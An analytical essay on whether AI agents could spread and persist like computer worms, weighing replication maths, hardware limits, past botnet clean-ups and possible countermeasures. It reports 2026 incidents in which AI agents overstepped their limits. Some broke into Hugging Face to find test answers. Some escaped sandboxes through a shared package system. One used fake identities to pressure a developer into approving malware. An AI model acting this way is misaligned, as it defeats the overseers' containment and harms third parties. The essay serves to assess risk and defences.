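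The Mirai malware (2016) got into routers, cameras and similar devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, so it didn't need a sophisticated flaw. Its operators used the hijacked devices to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. Engadget reports that the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and knocked Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. Mirai couldn't get into a device whose owner had changed the password. Restarting a device removed the malware, but Mirai could soon infect the device again.

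All five relied on weaknesses that their writers had chosen in advance, so each could infect only machines with those weaknesses. Rohlf writes that early worms could reach double-digit percentages of internet hosts within hours. That may be true of Morris's worm, if the guess about its spread was right. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, but those were well under 0.1% of the machines online.

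### Why worms became rarer

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, according to Halstead and Righetti. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Rohlf gives several reasons for the decline, and they don't all apply equally to an AI system.

One reason is that good flaws are expensive, and a worm reveals the flaw it uses to everyone within hours, whereas spies and criminals can use one quietly for months. This deters a person who has one valuable flaw and other uses for it. It would be less of a deterrent to an agent instructed to spread, or to people if AI made such flaws easy to find.

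Software is also harder to attack than it used to be. Rohlf gives the example of address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a running program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily direct the program to them. This obstructs an AI attacker as much as a human one, but only for attacks that corrupt a program's memory, not for those that exploit a weak password.

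Rohlf adds that software makers and users now patch flaws sooner. But owners can be slow to install patches. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. The adaptive worm from the Toronto experiment, which read new advisories as it ran, would give owners even less time to patch. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the worm exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

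The variety of modern systems is probably the weakest of these defences against an AI worm, since the Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each target on its mixed network. But the researchers had given each machine a known weakness, so the experiment can't show how often such a worm would find one elsewhere. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

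Rohlf's last reason is that attackers came to prefer stealth, and a worm's repetition makes it easier to detect. An agent can vary its methods, but it has to move a very large file. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off that favours defenders, because the faster an AI worm copies itself, the more obvious its multi-gigabyte transfers become.

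### How many attempts a copy needs

For a population that spreads by break-ins, the reproduction number is

R = a × s × T,

where a is the number of targets each copy tries per day, s is the share of those targets that are both vulnerable and able to run the model, and T is the number of days before somebody removes the copy. If a copy tries 40 targets a day and lasts ten days, it makes 400 attempts. It replaces itself if one target in 400 is suitable.

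For a population of worms to persist, it is enough for each copy to break into one new machine on average during its lifetime, no matter how early or late. A slow worm can therefore survive if it stays hidden long enough, but not if suitable targets are so rare that a typical copy never finds one.

Slammer could search at random because it was so fast. The older internet addressing system has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so 75,000 vulnerable machines come to roughly one address in 57,000. An infected machine sending thousands of packets a second could find a vulnerable machine in well under a minute. An agent that reasoned about 40 random addresses a day would take almost four years, so it would have to use an ordinary scanning program to discard most of the addresses and reason only about the promising ones.

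Scarcity also limits how large a population can get. As copies fill the suitable machines, more of their attempts land on machines that already have one. If a fraction i of the suitable machines is occupied, each copy produces only R × (1 − i) new ones. Growth stops when this equals one, so a pool of N machines ends up with

N × (1 − 1/R)

copies, provided that machines become vulnerable again after somebody cleans them.

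If there are 10,000 suitable machines and R is 1.5, the population levels off at about 3,300. Doubling the number of attempts per day raises R to 3 and the population to about 6,700. Doubling the number of suitable machines also raises R to 3, because each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, but it raises the population to about 13,300. If owners patch the machines they clean, the number of suitable machines falls, and the worm dies out once R falls below one and stays there.

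### The size of the payload

An AI worm that carries its own model has much more to copy than Slammer did. According to Air and colleagues, the largest replica in the Palisade experiments was about 119 GB. That is more than 300 million times Slammer's size. The table gives the time each transfer would take on a connection running at full speed. The 27-billion-parameter model is assumed to take one byte per parameter, about what the 119 GB replica used.

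| What the worm copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 30 millionths of a second |
| A 27-billion-parameter model | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Palisade's largest replica | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | over 1,000 GB | over 2 hours | over 22 hours |

These times rule out anything like Slammer's ten-minute outbreak, but they matter much less for slow growth. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and even the transfer of two hours and 39 minutes takes up only about 1 percent of that. A copy also needs to send the weights only to machines it has already broken into, so it doesn't spend this time on failed attempts. An AI worm might be detected sooner than ten days, though, because a stolen GPU running at full power is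 easier to notice than a stolen password.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle. The 119 GB model needs two H100s, and few servers reachable from the internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. Their experiments supplied suitable targets, each of which also stored login details where the agent could find them, which real web applications rarely do.

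A larger model is less likely to spread, mostly because s, the share of suitable targets, is smaller, and much less because the model takes longer to copy.

### Smaller, borrowed and divided models

The simplest way around the size objection is to use a smaller model. Qwen3.6-27B replicated in a third of its runs on a single A100, and Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking while GPUs become more common. A smaller model can run on more machines but tends to be worse at breaking into them. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how quickly small models improve.

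A worm can also have each new machine download the weights from a public site, so the attacking machine doesn't have to upload a large file. In some of the Palisade runs, agents did this without any suggestion from the researchers, after working out that the model was available on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and data. The new machine still has to receive the whole file and have the hardware to run the model, and the site could refuse the download.

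In another design, only some of the infected machines run a model. Guan and colleagues had their worm install one wherever it found a GPU, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. A hijacked camera could then help the worm reach new targets without doing any inference. But the copies that depend on a GPU machine stop working if it becomes unavailable and they can't reach another.

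A worm could avoid carrying a model by using stolen credentials to reach a commercial one through its API, a variant that TechRadar says Anthropic also considers. The worm would then be almost as portable as Slammer, but the company that runs the model could cut off its access.

Anthropic's experiment with television boxes split one model across many devices, which greatly increases the number of possible targets. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that teams of engineers write patches for phones and computers, whereas people usually fix a flawed home router by throwing it away and buying a new one. Cheap devices are therefore likely to have a high *s* and a long *T*, but their *a* is low because they run a capable model so slowly.

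By the earlier estimate, Gemma 4 on such boxes would take 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy. A copy that lasts 100 days has time for 16 to 34 attempts, so between 3 and 6 percent of them must succeed for the population to hold steady. That rate could be achievable among devices with no passwords, but it would be much harder to reach among devices with even basic protection. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called their own estimate of the spread rough, since it relied on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

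A worm that began on cheap devices might later speed up by breaking into a data centre. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic also warned of this. But data centre machines are the kind that owners are most likely to be watching.

### Whether models can find a way in

In 2024, Rohlf argued that an AI system would need "sophisticated, real-time exploitation capabilities that no existing model possesses" to seize control, unless it could raise money instead. He also expected AI agents to have trouble with remote systems because they could not examine the software closely. He observed that human attackers have the same problem and often resort to phishing or help from insiders.

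His description of the models stayed roughly accurate for more than a year. Halstead and Righetti write that between July 2025 and January 2026, leading models were already good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into working attacks. They say the ability to build working attacks improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises. After getting access to the internet, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to look for them. OpenAI says that in one case a model combined stolen credentials with zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to patch) to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one system.

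This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of visibility would keep AI systems out of remote targets. But it doesn't show that they are reliable, which Rohlf's standard also required. About 700 agents took part in the activity involving Hugging Face, and the number of successful attacks is little evidence of reliability without the number of failures.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during security exercises by simpler means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. In one case, after failing to reach the fictional target of its exercise, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 others and eventually compromised one company's application.

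That incident allows a rough calculation of R. Anthropic says each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At one successful break-in per run, a copy that survived for ten days would break into about 7 to 24 systems. R would be far above one if every break-in produced a machine that could run the model. If only one in a hundred did, R would be between 0.07 and 0.24, and a copy would have to last 42 to 142 days to replace itself.

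The one-in-a-hundred figure is hypothetical, and the success rate comes from a single case that is known only because the attack worked. Access to an application can also give much less than control of the machine it runs on. Still, the calculation makes it plausible that hardware would limit a model of this quality more than its skill at breaking into machines would.

The UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos 5 break into a simulated network to retrieve a piece of data. After its first efforts failed, the model created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software developer into approving malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Rohlf said humans also turn to deceiving people when a technical attack is too difficult. He treated this as a sign of how difficult technical attacks are, but an AI agent that can deceive people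 doesn't always have to overcome that difficulty.

So by 2026, his claim about exploitation no longer held for the best models. But those models are not the most likely to spread, because their developers guard the weights and the models probably need far more hardware than a typical hijacked server has. The strongest form of premise 4 requires a single model that can break into machines and is small enough to run on them. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, but those models may still be too large to run on one GPU.

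### Missing isolation and defeated isolation

Rohlf was also optimistic because of sandboxing. He called securing agents "fairly straightforward and well understood", except for prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that hijacks an agent's instructions. He pointed out that web browsers and phones had long used the same techniques to contain untrusted programs. The 2026 incidents test this claim in different ways.

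In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the evaluations, left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so they do not refute Rohlf's technical point.

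His practical reassurance is less convincing. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, and the company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own in July. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed the fourth. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything either, according to Axios. A well-understood technique gives no protection when someone fails to apply it, and here the failure lasted for months at a company that specialises in the risks of AI.

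OpenAI did have barriers, but its agents got around them. Sharma reports that many of the agents were supposed to work independently and without unrestricted internet access. They found they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software packages, and they routed requests through machines with limited outside connections. Axios draws the same contrast, reporting that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not exploit a zero-day flaw to reach the internet.

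Rohlf could answer that this was not correct isolation. He recommends keeping boundaries as simple as possible, and a package system that over a thousand agents can write to, with an indirect path to the internet, is not simple. This answer has some merit, and OpenAI responded by building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access, much as he would advise. But if every escape counts as proof that the isolation was incorrect, the claim that correct isolation is perfectly safe can never be proved false. The claim is also of limited use to an operator who has to decide beforehand whether a particular sandbox is good enough.

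A completely sealed sandbox is easier to secure, but most useful work requires connections, each of which the operator must secure. An agent that writes software needs to install packages, and one that does research needs to read websites.

Rohlf anticipated this kind of failure in his essay. He described an AI system escaping its own sandbox as a more tangible short-term concern than one attacking remote machines, because the system has direct access to the code and environment that confine it. Later events have supported this point more than his conclusion that secure infrastructure helps make autonomous replication extremely unlikely.

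In Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's investigation says the company found other, limited breakouts, and that none of those agents were thought to have left its network. If that is correct, an outer barrier held after an inner one failed, which is a good argument for having several barriers.

Sandboxes only help when an agent's operator wants to contain it. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and tells it to spread will not use a sandbox. Rohlf's argument is therefore strongest for models that companies keep on their own servers, and it barely applies when someone sets a model loose on purpose.

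### Whether any of these models copied itself

None of the accounts of these incidents describes a model copying its own weights to another machine. Anthropic reports that each of its runs involved a single instance of Claude, and that it found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. For its tests, OpenAI had itself started the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages. Air and colleagues note that a Mythos model's earlier escape from a sandbox also involved no transfer of weights and no replication.

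The closest thing to propagation was a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published during its exercise. Fifteen outside systems installed it, but the package was only a small piece of code, and the model itself did not spread. Along the way, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it also tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. These actions are a small part of the resource-gathering in the definition of ARA, but they served one exercise, and the attempt to pay failed.

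The incidents are much better evidence that agents can break into machines than that they would then copy themselves onto them. A model trying to get an answer key has no use for a copy of itself on the server where the key is stored. The incidents are still a concern, because an agent with a reason to replicate could have used the same access to do so wherever the hardware allowed.

### What AI could add to ordinary worms

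Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their attacks, not AI systems going rogue. Halstead and Righetti estimate part of that threat. Their report covers conventional worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. An AI system helps someone write the worm, but the worm doesn't carry a model, so the objections about size and the shortage of GPU servers don't apply.

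They identify the main bottleneck as what they call an elite exploit, an attack that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and works against widely used software. Part of their evidence is that WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared less than three months after the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's exploits in April 2017, which suggests that the other steps were comparatively easy.

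In a study with the Forecasting Research Institute, researchers asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to compare two situations. In one, AI stops improving. In the other, access to a leading model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work, and developers release such models openly without safeguards.

They then estimated the risk in two ways. First, they used a model that broke the risk into how many attackers would be capable, how many would be willing, and how much damage an attack would do. In this model, the better AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Second, they asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 about tripled, and median expected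 damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti present the figures as a guide to the order of magnitude. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. The estimates are also conditional on the AI reaching that level. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative.

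These numbers don't measure the probability of ARA, because a conventional worm earns no money, runs no model and has no strategy to change. But they show why someone who had an elite exploit and wanted to do as much damage as possible would have little reason to attach a 119 GB model to it. Carrying a model makes more sense for an attacker who lacks such an exploit and hopes to get into each machine through whatever ordinary weakness it has, as the Toronto worm did.

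Rohlf expects AI to help defenders considerably and attackers only marginally, since people can use the same models to find flaws and fix them. Halstead and Righetti asked about a policy based on that idea, giving vetted defenders unrestricted access to a model four months before its open release. The median respondent thought it would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be long enough. No head start would be long enough to protect Schneier's home router, because nobody can patch it.

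## Whether the copies could be shut down

Premise 5 is that if an agent did spread, its copies would outlast people's attempts to get rid of them. Air and colleagues write that once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins replicating, there is "no single off switch", and Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices. Defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

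There would be no single way to shut down every copy, but defenders might still keep their numbers down, as cities do with rats. How much the lack of a shutdown method matters depends on whether defenders need to eliminate the copies or only limit their spread.

### Containing a population and eradicating it

Defenders could try to stop the population from growing, to shrink it, or to remove every copy. Growth stops when the reproduction number, R, falls to one. Below one, the lower R is, the faster the population shrinks. If copies last ten days on average and each produces 0.8 new ones in that time, the population halves about every 35 days. If they produce none, it halves about every seven days.

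Removing every copy would take much longer than removing most of them. Even if the population halved every seven days, 10,000 copies would take about 23 days to fall to 1,000 and about three months to fall to one. This estimate assumes that the last copies are as easy to find as the first, which is unlikely because defenders find the conspicuous ones early.

The claim that ARA would be irreversible assumes that at least one copy would survive defenders' attempts to remove them all. Most of the harm, however, depends on whether defenders can stop the copies from spreading and reduce their number, because the number running affects how much money they can extort and how many machines they can attack. Twenty copies on forgotten servers would be a problem for the police, about as serious as a small gang.

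Survivors still matter, because they can multiply again if defenders relax or a new flaw appears. Ten copies that double every ten days become 10,000 in 100 days. But a small population can also die out by luck. If copies replicate and disappear at random, at constant rates, and R is above one, the chance that n survivors all die out is

(1/R)ⁿ.

At an R of 1.2, ten surviving copies have about a 16 percent chance of dying out, and three have about a 58 percent chance. Shutting down nearly all the copies therefore helps even if defenders miss a few.

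Shutting down every running copy of an open-weight model would not stop it permanently, because the weights would still be on thousands of disks and anyone who had them could start new copies.

### Conficker, Mirai and Emotet

Conficker, a worm that surfaced in November 2008, infected Windows computers and turned off their automatic updates and security software, according to DomainTools. A coalition called the Conficker Working Group responded with sinkholing, which meant taking control of internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so that the machines connected to defenders instead of attackers.

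*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing, even though the attackers had abandoned the botnet. It gives a median clean-up rate equivalent to a 37 percent fall in a year, according to a passage quoted by pewpewpew (2015) in the forum thread *vintage botnets*. At that rate, a million infections would fall to half a million in 18 months and to one in almost 30 years. Some of the decline may have come from people replacing their computers rather than cleaning them. Asghari told CIO, in *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, that the remaining machines "might remain infected forever".

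Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that the leading national clean-up programmes had helped, according to The Register (2015), which names those of Australia, Germany and Ireland. They suggest that some internet providers may have considered a neutralised botnet too small a threat to act on. That was reasonable for Conficker itself, since its makers could no longer use the infected machines. But about 284,000 of those machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another piece of malware, so leaving them alone could still do harm.

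Mirai, the malware that hijacked routers and cameras in 2016, held about 600,000 devices at its peak. Three men pleaded guilty over it in the United States in December 2017, but the code had been public for more than a year and other people were running their own versions. Internet providers warned customers with infected devices and limited them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget says worked very well. New versions kept appearing, so there is no final count of the devices that stayed infected.

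The quickest of these clean-ups targeted Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly through email attachments. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers that controlled it. They then used its update system to send infected computers a program that removed Emotet on 25 April. US authorities had counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the nine months or so before the seizure. Computers that could not reach the seized servers would not have received the program. By November, criminals were rebuilding the botnet.

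None of these efforts removed the threat for good, but defenders greatly reduced the harm from Conficker and Emotet by taking over the channels that carried instructions. A rogue AI population might have no such channel. Each copy that carried its own model could decide what to do next, so any copy that defenders missed would keep working, unlike a Conficker machine that no longer received instructions. Mozi, a botnet without a central server, gives some idea of the difficulty. Its machines passed instructions to one another, and a significant share of them were still active nearly two years after its takedown.

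### What a replica cannot easily hide

A replica that needs two H100s is much harder to overlook than an old worm, which can run on an office computer for years without the owner noticing. Two H100s rent for $120 to $190 a day, so whoever pays for them has a good reason to ask what they are being used for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference programs and network scanning as signs that defenders could look for. TechRadar adds unusual traffic between infected machines.

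Those signs are less useful where AI work is routine. A company that rents out GPUs sees large transfers and busy chips all day, and a copy of Qwen on a customer's server doesn't prove that a model copied itself there. Air and colleagues also found that their replicas did not all set themselves up the same way, so a description of one would not match all the others.

It is less clear how much the copies could change their appearance. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, told Engadget that some conventional worms can change both their code and their behaviour, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do the equivalent. Anthropic did not attempt this in its experiments. But a capable agent can try a different plan after a failure without new weights, so defenders could rely less on it behaving consistently than they could with Conficker, which behaved much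 the same from day to day unless its makers sent an update.

Cheap household devices are the closest match to the machines that stayed infected with Conficker, because few owners inspect or update them. But a model divided among fifteen television boxes stops whenever one of them is missing. If defenders cleaned one box in ten at random, about four-fifths of such groups would stop working until the cleaned boxes were replaced.

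### Where defenders can act

A cloud company can switch off every machine on an account, so copies running on rented hardware can be shut down account by account, even if no single action would stop them all. Identity checks on customers make each copy harder to set up and help link accounts that belong together. The checks miss an agent that uses a human sponsor's account, and they do little to stop one that takes over a lawful customer's machines. An agent could also avoid strict checks by renting suitable chips from the least careful company that offers them.

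Payment services can freeze an account or refuse a transfer, which affects agents that earn money through work or crime. Rohlf expects an agent to use cryptocurrency and online financial services, because an ordinary bank account would be harder to open without identity theft. Money in a cryptocurrency wallet is harder to freeze, but it is useful only if someone selling computing power will accept it. A population that steals all its computing power does not need to make payments.

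Internet providers can reach household devices that cloud companies and banks never see. Zhou and Freeman recommend the approach used against Mirai, in which providers tell customers about an infection and restrict their connection until they deal with it. This works best when the customer can fix the device or at least unplug it, and it does not help with a server in a data centre. Providers also have to spend money on a problem that mostly hurts other people, and the Conficker study suggests that some won't. They would have a stronger reason to act if the copies were attacking people than they had with Conficker, which had been abandoned.

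Device security rules can prevent infections. The UK now bans easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected products, which would have blocked Mirai's way in. The ban doesn't cover devices people already own or those sold in countries without such a rule. It also may not help with devices that require no password, like those in Anthropic's network test.

However, such rules can stop growth even with partial coverage. In the earlier example of 10,000 suitable machines and an R of 1.5, securing half the machines would cut R to 0.75. The population would die out even with 5,000 machines still unsecured. Bailey thinks the right response to AI worms is much like ordinary security, with patches, isolation and good passwords.

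AI developers can guard their weights, which keeps the most capable models from spreading. They can also search their test records for past intrusions, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urges other developers to do the same. Neither measure affects an open-weight model, and a theft is permanent, since a developer can't recall a file someone else has copied.

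Rohlf suggests designing models to identify themselves to the machines they communicate with, so that those machines could inspect them or limit their abilities by sending them certain text. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that bad actors could probably remove the feature or build models without it. He thinks it might still help because responsible developers would include it. It would help most if a responsible company's agent got loose by accident.

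A feature that lets any machine weaken a model by sending it text is also a security hole, because criminals could use it against the agents that defend a network. Rohlf acknowledges that engineers now regard deliberate backdoors as defects. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that people have many ideas for safeguards to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm, but "nothing robust so far".

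### Ten days against one hour

Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes each of their replications took with the median time to detect an intrusion, which was ten days in a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. They conclude that copies would appear faster than people could identify and remove them by hand.

Ten days is long enough for 240 to 480 replications in a row. If the population doubled each time, it would contain more copies than there are atoms in the solar system. Something other than copying time must therefore limit growth, most likely the supply of machines that an agent can both break into and run on. Air and colleagues supplied those machines, so their 30 to 60 minutes don't include the time needed to find them. If a copy lasts ten days and finds one usable machine every 20 days, R is 0.5 and the population shrinks, however quickly the copy can install itself.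 If it finds one every two days, R is 5 and the population grows.

The ten-day figure describes intrusions in general, many of them by people who were trying to avoid notice and didn't need to run a large model on the victim's hardware. A replica might not last as long. On the other hand, half of the intrusions took more than ten days to detect, and copies that last longer have more chances to replicate. If copies disappear at a constant rate, a median life of ten days means an average of more than 14, and R depends on the average. Copies can also survive for some time after they are detected.

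The first company to find a replica can tell others what to look for, so later copies may last a much shorter time than the first. This is more likely if the outbreak is sudden. An agent that spread slowly might be harder to notice, but it would also give defenders more time.

On television boxes, at the speeds Zhou and Freeman estimate for Gemma 4, the population would grow only about three- to tenfold in ten days, even with no failures. But nobody monitors a television box the way a company monitors its servers, so Mandiant's ten-day figure doesn't apply to infections there, which could last years, judging by Conficker.

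### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Rohlf thinks AI will help defenders much more than attackers. He starts from what security specialists call the defender's dilemma, which is that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs to find only one. His reasoning seems to be that attackers already have the advantage, so better tools would add little to it, whereas software that finds and repairs flaws in real time would remove much of the defenders' disadvantage.

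Halstead and Righetti reach a less reassuring conclusion by considering each stage separately. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it helps attackers turn those flaws into working attacks and defenders write patches. But patches protect people only once they are installed, and AI is less able to speed that up. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better models to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after release, unless policymakers find a way to speed up installation.

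The evidence on how quickly people install patches is incomplete and partly old. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users had installed a given patch after about 100 days. Owners of servers running Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, responded much faster to the 2021 attacks on it, patching 80 percent of servers within ten days and more than 92 percent within 23. Halstead and Righetti point out that this may be faster than usual because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Even so, an agent that can read a security notice and start work on an attack the same day would have had ten days in which at least a fifth of the servers were unpatched.

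They think the balance could shift toward defenders after 6 to 12 months, as companies release new software that they have already checked with AI. Major attacks may also frighten people into improving their security, as seems to have happened with worms after 2005. But they think the long-term effect is unclear, because AI may keep finding flaws in existing software and people may write much more software.

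Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 previously unknown flaws during testing, which is good evidence that AI can find them in large numbers. This supports Rohlf if the software's makers find the flaws first and users install the fixes, but it supports his critics if an attacker with a similar model finds them first.

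Anthropic has also worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. But in June 2026 its researchers noted that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public and that only some owners have patched. Patches for these flaws often exist already, so the main task left is installing them, the stage where Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help least.

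Rohlf's prediction is therefore most plausible for large companies that test their own software and update it automatically, and least plausible for old devices and neglected servers, where a population of copies would be hardest to remove. An overall gain for defenders could do almost nothing to protect those machines, though it might still keep R below one by making suitable machines scarce.

### Last resorts

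In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if everything else had failed. The AI system he imagines is far more dangerous than the definition of ARA requires. It has spread worldwide, can function without human maintainers, and threatens the survival of the government or of humanity. He considers three responses and does not expect any of them to be reliable.

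The most destructive way to shut down the copies would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse from one explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be better shielded than the homes and power lines around them. The pulse could also cripple the electricity supply that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

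Shutting down the internet would stop copies from coordinating and spreading, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety, industrial control systems and military communications. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- *Withdrawing the routes.* The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
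- *Disabling the address book.* The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI system could simply use the numerical addresses.
- *Cutting physical connections.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

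Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the copies. People would still have to remove them from the infected machines, without the internet to organise the work.

The third response is to release other software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would track down its copies and delete them. He considers these tools relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. They would have to break into machines and spread as effectively as their target, so they could become a second population that nobody controls. A built-in kill switch would reduce that danger, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it. Defenders would have one advantage, since they could run their tools in whole data centres while the rogue system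 had to use whatever hardware it could find.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. These would cause much less damage, and he says they would probably be better whenever defenders can identify the machines involved. His pessimism about global measures is therefore little evidence that a few thousand replicas on rented or hijacked servers could not be shut down. He recommends that governments and companies plan joint responses in advance, because a crisis would leave too little time to negotiate them.

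They would also need to work out who, if anyone, controlled the copies. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs before settling on an international response was to establish who or what was behind the attack. If a foreign government controls the copies, diplomacy or threats might get it to call them off, but if no one controls them, there is nobody to negotiate with.

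## Whether self-sustaining copies add to the danger from AI

Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still doubt premise 6, that the surviving population is dangerous. A few thousand rogue copies would exist alongside criminals who use the same models and far more AI systems that companies run on purpose. The question is how much the rogue copies would add to the harm those two groups can already do.

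### The case for alarm

Kinniment and colleagues worry mainly that nobody could put limits on what a large population of copies might do. A test measures one agent for a few hours or days, while the copies could run for years. They could spend money on faster computing and on fine-tuning themselves, and they might improve at skills that matter for catastrophes, such as designing bioweapons. Even crude harms, such as blackmail or paying people to commit crimes, would grow with the number of copies.

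This argument is mainly about uncertainty. A developer has reason to distrust its own test results once copies are running outside its control, but the argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), describes a point of no return at ARA with "full adaptation", when a system can hide and resist shutdown as well as replicate. Its original weights would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete them, and copies could lie dormant on home computers. He thinks that shutting down the internet for long enough to stop them would starve cities. He gives a 60 percent chance that such a system would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

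He does not expect this from the first systems capable of ARA, which he thinks may be dumb enough that people can stop them. He also expects AI that can replicate but not fully adapt to do more good than harm, which would encourage people to keep developing it. He mainly proposes a nonproliferation treaty, because no country acting alone can recall an open-weight model.

Segerie argues more convincingly that the copies would be permanent than that their permanence would lead to loss of control. The Conficker worm stayed on nearly a million computers for six years without becoming any more capable. His argument for loss of control relies on the copies improving, partly through natural selection.

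### The AI that people run on purpose

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in a reply to Segerie under the essay (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*). He points out that rogue copies would operate at the fringes of society and have to keep evading people who want to remove them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew big enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police as well.

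Ngo grants that a superintelligent system could do all this, and that the result would be terrible. His doubts are about models of roughly human ability or slightly above. While those were struggling to keep themselves running, people would be deploying millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want. Some would have very sensitive jobs, such as helping to build the next generation of AI. Ngo is more worried about AI in such jobs subverting important human institutions.

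An agent's access can matter more than the number of copies. An agent that can alter the training of a company's next model could affect every copy of that model, whereas ten thousand agents on rented servers have no such access. The incidents of 2026 also fit Ngo's view, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations were all running in tests that companies had set up, and none was supporting itself.

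Donald Hobson, another commenter, compares this reasoning to ignoring a snake bite because a hand grenade will kill you first. He is right that a larger danger does not remove a smaller one. But Ngo's argument is still relevant to where limited effort should go, and many measures against the larger danger, such as guarding model weights and monitoring agents, also reduce the smaller one.

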